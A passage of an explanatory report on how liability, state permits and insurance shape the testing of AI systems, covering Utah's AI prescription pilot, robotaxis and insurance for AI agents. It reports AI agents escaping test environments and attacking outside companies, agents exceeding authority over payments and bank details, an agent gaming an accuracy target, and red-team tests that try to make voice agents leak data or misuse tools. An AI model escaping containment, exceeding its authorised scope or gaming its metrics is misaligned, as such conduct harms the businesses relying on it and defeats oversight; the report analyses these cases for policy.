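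In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) discuss a related doctrine that lets a drug manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. They argue that the doctrine works differently when AI advises patients directly, because there is no physician between the AI and the patient.

The agreement gives pharmacies no protection. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI, and Drug Topics (2026) notes that they can measure a patient's blood pressure, which the AI can't. A pharmacist who misses an obvious danger could also be liable, and the agreement includes no payment to pharmacies for extra checks.

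Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, according to Fortune (2026). The insurer would pay the man's $500,000 only up to the policy's limit and subject to its exclusions. The state now says companies in its pilots must carry such insurance or self-insure, and must not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Self-insurance would be worth little to him if the start-up didn't have the money to pay a judgment.

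Neither requirement appears in the agreement Doctronic signed in 2025. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm from its products. The state has since listed changes to those terms among its improvements to the pilot.

The man would also have to discover that the renewal was a mistake. Blood thinners can cause bleeding even when a physician prescribes them correctly, so he might never suspect the AI. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision for review, but it exempts the AI from a state rule requiring telehealth providers to give patients their medical records. He might need to use federal privacy law or a lawsuit to find out what the AI asked him. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wants medical boards to require records that show what the AI relied on and how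 a clinician responded.

### The physicians' objections

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it was running. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without that review patients could spend years on outdated treatment.

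The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was still checking every renewal. It also pointed to Doctronic's monthly reports and the state's power to cancel the pilot. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were already in danger, but it doesn't defend the later stages, when a physician no longer checks every renewal.

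The American College of Physicians (2026) made a more careful objection in June. It argued that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe, and that physicians may trust its recommendations too readily. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence before anyone allowed renewals without a physician's prior approval. The state has begun an independent review and formed a working group with the board.

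Doctronic's best reply, made in its application, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the fair comparison is with a busy physician rather than a careful examination. Its co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the harm from missed medication to difficulty getting prescriptions. Mello also thinks the access problem is real and that the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal. But comparing the AI with busy physicians requires data on the errors both make, and the published results measure only whether physicians agree with the AI.

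### The permit's effect and liability's effect

The permit offers a much more immediate reward for testing than liability does. Suppose a company renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and each physician review costs $5. Reviewing only a 10% sample would save $450,000 a year, but the company can't do this until its results satisfy the state. Suppose the AI also makes 50 serious errors a year, each costing a patient $40,000, and one in ten leads to a successful claim. Halving the errors would save $100,000 a year in claims, and some of that saving might go to the insurer.

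However, a company advances under the permit by showing that its AI's decisions match its reviewers', so it has little reason to choose strict reviewers. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates to measure but sets no minimum for them. Doctronic's 91% rate would fail Nolla's 95% standard and its 97% rate would pass, so the choice of measure could determine whether physicians keep reading the renewals.

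The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but this is hard to reconcile with the company's costs. Once physicians stop reading every renewal, they mainly spend time on the cases the AI escalates, so the company saves money each time the AI approves a case instead. Doctronic's agreement also uses the AI's approval rate as a performance benchmark. A careful regulator can still refuse changes that make the AI less cautious, and so far the state has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

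One serious reported injury could be very expensive for Nolla even if the patient never sued. The company must report it within 24 hours, stop autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review, which would probably cost more per prescription than the $4.99 monthly fee. This gives Nolla a strong reason to prevent injuries but also a reason not to look hard for them, so the state's plan to have outside auditors read the decision logs is important.

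Doctronic's two products offer some evidence that state supervision has done more than liability to encourage safeguards. People harmed by either its public health chatbot or its prescribing system could sue the company, but the state's agreement covers only the prescribing system. If Doctronic and the state are right that Mindgard's findings don't apply to the prescribing system, the company built stronger safeguards where it needed a permit. Prescribing is more dangerous than answering questions, so Doctronic might have built them anyway. But the published agreement rates, the 250 reviews for each group of medicines and the removal of two drugs all came from the state's supervision, not from a lawsuit.

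## Robotaxis and driver-assistance software

Driving has the longest public record of injuries and claims of any AI service because people generally know when a car has hit them, whereas a patient may never learn that an AI renewed the wrong drug. Companies sell automated driving in two ways that divide responsibility very differently. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, sells rides in driverless cars. Tesla mostly sells cars whose software can steer, brake and accelerate while the owner watches the road and stays responsible.

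The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by how much a person must still do. At Level 2, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the driver can look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no supervision in the conditions it is built for, such as the streets of a mapped city.

| Product | Who watches the road | Who answers for the driving | Status in late 2026 |
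|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's rides | Nobody in the car | Waymo | In 15 US cities, but off the freeways |
| Tesla's supervised software | The driver | Mainly the driver | On sale |
| Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | The driver, only when the car asks | Mercedes-Benz, while the system is on | Withdrawn in January |
| Tesla's Cybercab rides | Nobody in the car | Tesla | Started in Austin in September, under federal audit |

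### No driver to blame

If a Waymo car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, there is no driver for her to sue, and the passenger only bought a ride. Waymo is both provider and deployer, and the cyclist never agreed to a liability cap. The company can still argue that she or a motorist caused the crash, but it can't argue that a driver in its car should have been paying attention. Its remote staff sometimes give a car extra information about a confusing scene, but they work on Waymo's behalf.

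Waymo describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. The company sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behavior and its operations, and checks each new version of its software against them before release. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

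California's legal minimum is much easier to meet. Under the state's April 2026 rules, a company must drive a car 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That is enough to reveal frequent bad driving but not rare, severe mistakes. By the arithmetic used for the Utah prescriptions, 50,000 miles without a serious-injury crash is compatible with a rate as high as 60 per million miles, while the rate for human drivers in Waymo's areas is about 0.21. A company would need some 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars were no worse than those drivers.

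### What the crash record shows

The best-known early evidence is a comparison of insurance claims by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars still had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer brakes and safety features explain little of the difference. An earlier study of only 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

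Insurance claims are useful because they measure what liability costs. But Waymo helped produce the study, and the company's website still lists the larger one as under peer review. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility. Claims data also exclude harm for which nobody files a claim.

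Waymo's newer figures count crashes instead, whoever was at fault. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

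The human benchmark comes from police records in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. For injuries, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

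Independent researchers got a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same places, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For the latter, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot. That comparison depends on the researchers' judgement about which of 736 Waymo incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and they chose 22%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

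These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. Nobody can make the same calculation for its competitors. Companies have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated-driving incidents involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, even though the number NHTSA recorded rose from 537 to 1,021. These rates are uncertain because the paper had to estimate total mileage by extrapolating Waymo's figures and averaging two estimates of its market share. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor scrapes in 2025, which would have lowered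 the rate even if the cars drove no better.

### Breaking the rules without hitting anyone

Waymo's most persistent failures in 2026 hardly appear in these figures. Its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes where people were working. The company recalled thousands of cars over this in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In the Bay Area, three cars later entered an active closure on Highway 101. Another Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280.

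California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order covered only California. This was Waymo's second freeway halt in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over closed lanes and once because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

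Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses, driving past them when they had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

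Waymo pays no damages when one of its cars illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child. If the company chose tests only for the claims they would prevent, it would give this failure little weight until a child was hit. Regulators acted earlier because they count the violation itself. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the state has also given police the power to cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. A mistake can therefore have consequences for the company even when nobody is hurt.

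People also drive into closed lanes and past stopped school buses, and the published figures include no human rate for comparison. With so few injuries, Waymo may well be safer overall than human drivers despite these lapses. But alignment verification is supposed to find lapses like these, in which the car completes the trip and satisfies the passenger while the software breaks a rule that protects someone else.

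### A driver who stays responsible

Supervised driving relies on the customer to catch the software's mistakes. If Tesla's software misses a stop sign, the driver is supposed to notice and brake. But people are bad at watching a system that nearly always works. IIHS warns that the monotony wears down their attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Staying ready for the next mistake may get harder as the software improves.

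On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was badly injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation figures cover only Tesla's share, so the jury must have put the total loss at about $129 million. The plaintiffs argued that the name Autopilot misled people and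 showed the jury Elon Musk's public claims about the system. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Business groups object to making carmakers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

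The punitive damages matter more for testing than the division of fault does. Suppose a camera that detects when a driver looks away would cost Tesla $60 million and prevent one crash like this. The camera is worth installing, because the crash did $129 million of harm. But if Tesla pays only its share of the compensation, preventing the crash saves it $42.6 million, so it loses money by installing the camera. With the punitive award, the crash costs Tesla $243 million, nearly twice the total harm, so installing the camera saves it money.

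Punitive damages aren't a reliable incentive, because juries award them to punish bad conduct rather than to match a company's liability to the loss, and a company can settle before a jury hears the case. It is also reasonable to argue that McGee should bear most of the loss, because he took his eyes off the road. But the maker can foresee, measure and design for a driver's carelessness, and Tesla's advertising influenced how careful its customers thought they had to be.

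### Tesla's own taxis

Tesla can no longer defend itself by blaming an inattentive driver when it sells rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The company put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, as Tesla did for the Cybercab. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, instead asked the regulator to approve its vehicles and received approval in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

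NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the car. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules. Tesla also needs permission from some states. In June 2026, a California State Assembly briefing described Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state.

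Tesla's Cybercab could eventually provide a useful comparison, because Tesla would be responsible for the driving in its taxis, while the driver is responsible in the cars it sells. If Tesla published crashes and mileage for both, researchers could start to see whether it releases software more cautiously when it is responsible for the driving.

### The narrow limits of Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz tried a position between the two. From late 2023 it offered American customers Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let the driver look away from the road, and it accepted responsibility for the driving while the system was on. The driver still had to take over when alerted.

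The company made that promise only where it could be fairly sure of the result. Drive Pilot worked in highway traffic jams at up to 40 miles an hour, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. Particle.news' *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist* adds that the system needed a mapped highway, daylight, clear weather, readable lane lines and often a car in front. These limits excluded most hard-to-test situations, such as a child running into a dark street.

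They also removed most of the reasons to buy it. It cost about $2,500 a year. A commuter who spent half an hour of every working day in suitable traffic could look away from the road for roughly 115 hours a year, at a cost of about $22 an hour. Anyone who drove home after dark would get fewer hours.

Mercedes-Benz withdrew Drive Pilot in January 2026, citing modest demand and high costs. WardsAuto reports that the new S-Class sold in the United States instead has a more capable Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. The company is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour, so it hasn't given up on taking responsibility for the driving.

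The switch shows how liability can discourage a safer product. S&P Global (2026) attributes the split between the two kinds of system to liability, which falls on the manufacturer at Level 3 and above. A maker that needs to verify everything its car might do can offer only a traffic-jam feature. If it asks the customer to supervise, it can sell software for a whole city and leave her responsible for the mistakes it didn't find. Law firms and invoice companies can make the same choice by adding a human reviewer whose main function is to take the blame.

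### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also had no driver to blame, but its conduct after a crash was much worse than Waymo's record would lead one to expect of a robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

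Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from showing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct its account in a second report ten days after the crash. It later admitted filing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The agreement also required a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, also reports a $1.5 million civil penalty and a recall of all 950 of Cruise's cars.

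The two penalties were small compared with the value of the permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) records that on October 24 the state suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide. If a full report raises a company's chance of losing a $1 billion permit by 10 percentage points, leaving out the worst detail is worth an average of $100 million to the company. A $2 million penalty won't deter that omission, but the risk of losing the permit for lying might.

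A company that is fully liable for its mistakes has to pay for each one, and it often has the only good recording of what happened, which gives it a reason to withhold that recording. Liability therefore needs a separate duty to report, with penalties large enough to deter withholding and a regulator who can get the recording.

### How much liability explains

Comparing Waymo with Tesla's customers can't establish that liability explains Waymo's low injury rate. Waymo chooses its streets, maintains its own fleet, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, and can take every car off the freeway within days. Tesla relies mainly on cameras in cars that other people own and drive almost anywhere. Waymo also needs permits and passengers' trust, and losing them after a terrible crash could hurt it far more than a lawsuit would.

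Liability explains even less about why some companies publish their data and others don't. Cruise and Zoox also ran driverless cars, but neither published the mileage outsiders would need to calculate its crash rate. Waymo may publish because its results are good. That would make commercial sense, but it doesn't help anyone judge a company whose results are bad.

Companies' choices about what to sell are better evidence. Mercedes-Benz kept Drive Pilot within narrow limits when it was responsible for the driving, then offered broader software that its customers had to supervise. High costs and weak demand contributed to that decision, but both resulted partly from the limits. Liability probably makes a company more careful about where it lets the software drive unsupervised. It also gives the company a reason to use human supervision as a cheap substitute for testing.

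### Office work without crash reports

AI agents that do office work have neither mileage figures nor police reports. In the earlier example, a provider had reason to test only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the harm its errors caused. A robotaxi company can end up paying for nearly 100% of the harm from serious injuries, because victims notice them and there is no driver to share liability. A law firm whose clients claim for only one error in five pays for 20%.

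The missing mileage is the easiest gap to fill. A furniture maker could require its invoice provider to report how many invoices the agents handled as well as how many errors anyone found, since 50 known errors would be a low rate for a million invoices but a high one for a thousand. It could also have experienced clerks check random samples of the agents' work and of other clerks' work, to find out whether the agents are worse than the people they replaced.

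The freeway ban also suggests that it is better to respond to a bad test by restricting the agent than by cancelling the whole contract. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details without authority, the furniture maker can withdraw that permission, even if no money went missing, and keep the agent matching invoices. It should restore the permission only after the agent passes new tests on altered bank details, since the school-bus incidents continued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

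## Insurance for AI agents

Insurers of AI agents have very few past claims to set prices from, whereas car insurers have decades of them. Insurance also creates moral hazard, which an insurer can reduce by demanding test results, charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. Shavell showed that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful a company is. Until recently, most insurers hardly asked companies about AI.

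### Cover that never mentioned AI

Many businesses have unintended insurance against AI mistakes because their policies neither expressly include nor exclude such losses. Insurers call this silent cover. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system. Technology errors and omissions insurance, which protects software companies against claims over faulty products, could pay when an agent fails.

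*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies like these. The estimate is from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and so benefits if businesses worry about their existing cover.

Silent cover gives a provider no reward for testing. If two invoice-checking companies pay the same premium and only one spends $60,000 a year on tests, its insurer keeps the savings from fewer claims. The company that tests is left with higher costs than its rival.

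It is also unclear when silent cover pays out. After AI agents from three developers escaped test environments and attacked outside companies, cyber insurers began reviewing their policy wording. One question is whether an autonomous agent fits the usual definition of an attacker (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*).

### Exclusions for generative AI

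An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Two apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or causes "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation.

The broader of the two excludes all of those losses if they arise from generative AI. The narrower one, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury. For separate product-liability policies, the Insurance Services Office wrote a form that excludes bodily injury and property damage. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives their shared definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning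 system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition covers practically every agent that runs on a language model.

If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a cleaning fluid is safe near a flame and she burns herself, an insurer using the broader form wouldn't pay. The forms make no difference to the furniture maker when its agent pays a fraudster, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own lost money.

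Some insurers want to go much further. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover merely because someone claimed that AI was involved. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

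More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file to use the ISO forms. Rosanes (2026) reports 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force by August in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

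Insurers don't always use an approved exclusion. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

In theory, an insurance exclusion strengthens the incentive to test for a company that can afford to pay for the losses it causes, because its insurer no longer covers them. A judgment-proof provider, which doesn't have the money to pay large damages, still has little reason to prevent large losses and now has no insurance to cover them.

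Exclusions also apply equally to companies that tested their agents thoroughly and those that didn't. They may even discourage businesses from keeping good records, since a business whose policy excludes AI losses is better off if nobody can show that AI caused the loss.

### Policies that cover AI by name

A small market has grown alongside the exclusions for affirmative cover, meaning policies that explicitly cover losses caused by AI. Munich Re has offered one called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays out if the AI performs worse. Armilla AI, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla AI, 2026). Its policy covers underperformance, false statements and regulatory violations, according to CSIS.

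Munich Re's approach ties payment directly to measured performance, so someone has to measure it. But an agent can meet an accuracy target without doing its job. The invoice agent that approves everything would be right 99.2% of the time, so it would never trigger a payout under a policy with a 99% target.

Cowbell announced a broader policy for small and medium-sized American businesses in November 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), cover starts on January 1, 2027, and pays after an "AI Incident". Such incidents include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, giving inaccurate or unsafe answers, or operating outside its controls. The policy can cover both the business's own losses, such as money it can't recover, and claims by others. Cowbell didn't give a maximum payout in the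 announcement.

One of Cowbell's examples closely resembles the invoice job. In it, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays cancelled orders and duplicate invoices without a person's approval, and one supplier goes into liquidation while still holding the money. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) explains that Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them. Cowbell can collect some of this information through connections to tools such as Claude and ChatGPT.

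These conditions give the furniture maker a good reason to restrict what its agent may do. They are less likely to show how often the agent is wrong, because a business can monitor an agent and limit its permissions without checking a sample of its decisions.

The furniture maker also didn't build the agent. An insurer that pays a claim can generally take over its customer's right to sue the provider, but the disclaimers and liability caps in the customer's contract still apply. If the provider supplied the agent "as is", it pays neither the premium nor the claim. Car insurers charge more for some models than for others. If insurers likewise charged deployers according to whose agent they used, providers would have a reason to test their agents.

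### ElevenLabs' insured voice agents

In some arrangements, the provider gets the insurance, and the insurer wants tests first. ElevenLabs sells AI voice agents that handle customer support, sales and scheduling. It announced on February 11, 2026, that it had become the first company with insurance for such agents under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026).

The standard has 51 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an explanation published by ElevenLabs, breaks them down into 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory and the rest depend on what the agent does. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks:

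1. AIUC and the provider decide which agent to certify and look for missing safeguards.
2. The provider fixes the gaps, with help from AIUC.
3. AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated conversations, trying to make it invent facts, leak data or use tools without permission.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues a certificate if the agent meets the standard.

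Schellman was the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited. BSI, the British standards body, also audits companies' controls. A certificate lasts a year, and the full audit is annual, but AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents, covering 14 risk categories. Many of these tests come close to alignment verification, because they check whether an agent stays within its permissions when someone tries to persuade it to exceed them.

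The number of tests is only limited evidence that the agents are reliable. ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but didn't say how many tests the agents failed. Even if they passed all of them, each category had only about 417 tests on average. By the calculation used for the Utah prescriptions, passing all 417 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.7% on tests of that kind. The rate in ordinary calls may be much lower, because real callers are usually less hostile than the simulated ones.

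A general test also can't check each customer's own rules, such as a shop's returns policy. ElevenLabs estimates that building an agent on its platform gets a customer up to 75% of the way to its own certification. The property website Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks, with under two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. That is little work for the customer, but it also leaves little time to explain the company's rules to a tester.

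ElevenLabs gives an agent's incorrect answer to a customer as an example of an insurable loss. It did not disclose the premium or maximum payout, and it described the insurers only as "leading insurers". Zeno.FM's description of its podcast *AIUC-1*, with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, refers to insurance through Lloyd's of London. CSIS puts AIUC's maximum payout at $50 million per policyholder.

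### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser compares this to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Providers also choose their own auditor and decide which agent to submit. Schellman says the AIUC team works with clients to fix weaknesses in their agents before testing, which improves the agents but means that AIUC tests agents it has helped to fix.

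AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Harbor, a start-up that also measures and insures agents, makes the same argument in Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). The argument is good in principle, because an ordinary auditor doesn't pay when a company it approved fails.

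AIUC's incentive to certify agents accurately depends on how much of each loss it keeps. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched with $15 million in funding, less than a third of one maximum claim. Other insurers must therefore carry most of the risk on large policies, while AIUC earns money from certification. Those insurers would probably stop backing AIUC if its certificates proved worthless, but they might need several years of claims to find out.

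The timing of the tests also matters, because a provider could replace the model behind its agent the day after a quarterly test. Harbor measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, and blocks decisions that break the customer's rules. This catches changes sooner than quarterly tests would, provided the customer has written down the rules that matter.

### When a premium discount pays for testing

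An insured provider that cares only about profit will test when

> cost of testing < cut in the premium + fall in the losses it still pays itself

The provider in the earlier example makes 200 errors a year, each costing customers $1,000. It has promised full compensation, and customers discover half the errors, so its insurer pays out $100,000 a year and charges a premium of $130,000, which also covers its own expenses and profit. The $60,000 test programme would halve the errors and therefore the claims. If the policy has no deductible, the provider gains only what the insurer takes off the premium.

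| Discount for testing | Provider saves | Result after paying for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Loses $60,000 |
| 10% | $13,000 | Loses $47,000 |
| 25% | $32,500 | Loses $27,500 |
| 50% | $65,000 | Gains $5,000 |

The discount has to exceed 46%. An insurer that could verify that claims had halved might offer 50%, and then insurance would do better than liability alone. Under liability alone, the provider wouldn't test, because the programme would save it only $50,000 in compensation. The insurance discount would also save the provider part of the insurer's margin.

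But an insurer with few past claims can't reliably tell whether the programme will halve claims, so it would probably start with a much smaller discount. A deductible helps only a little. If the provider kept 20% of each claim, testing would save it another $10,000, but the premium would also be lower, and the necessary discount would rise slightly, to 48%.

A provider may also find a cheaper way to earn the discount. Suppose a $20,000 certificate earns 25% off the premium but doesn't reduce errors at all. The provider gains $12,500, net of the certificate's price. The insurer now collects $97,500 and still pays $100,000 in claims, so it has good reason to stop recognising the certificate, but only once it has seen enough claims to rule out bad luck.

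For now, winning sales is probably a stronger motive for certification than lowering premiums. If a company wins one contract worth $60,000 in profit because of its certificate, that profit covers the cost of the whole test programme, even without a discount on premiums. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 certification would be that buyers ask for it. In that case, how good the testing needs to be depends largely on how closely buyers read the audit report.

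### Test scores instead of past claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) makes the most detailed case for insurers as monitors. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which would profit from much of what the report recommends. The co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole report.

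Trout and colleagues argue that past claims are a poor guide to AI agents because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. They propose using scores from performance tests to fill some of the gaps in claims data, as cyber insurers can do with the results of a simulated break-in. Insurers would also encourage or require regular testing, and might ask for a technical investigation before settling a major claim.

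If insurers did this, a provider could lower its premium before it had a claims record. But a test score doesn't measure losses, which also depend on what the customer uses the agent for. Insurers would need to find out whether agents with better scores lead to fewer or smaller claims. That is a good reason to build the shared incident database that Trout and colleagues also recommend.

Historical parallels support testing and data sharing but fit AI agents only in part. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Its engineers could test one lamp and expect the next to behave the same way, but an agent's behavior can change overnight when the provider updates its model. The Closed Claims Project pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply. Pooling claims involving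 agents could also improve safety, but only for mistakes that somebody noticed.

Underwriters may not yet see a need for their customers to manage AI risk better. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed it adequately. But in another, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

### One fault and thousands of claims

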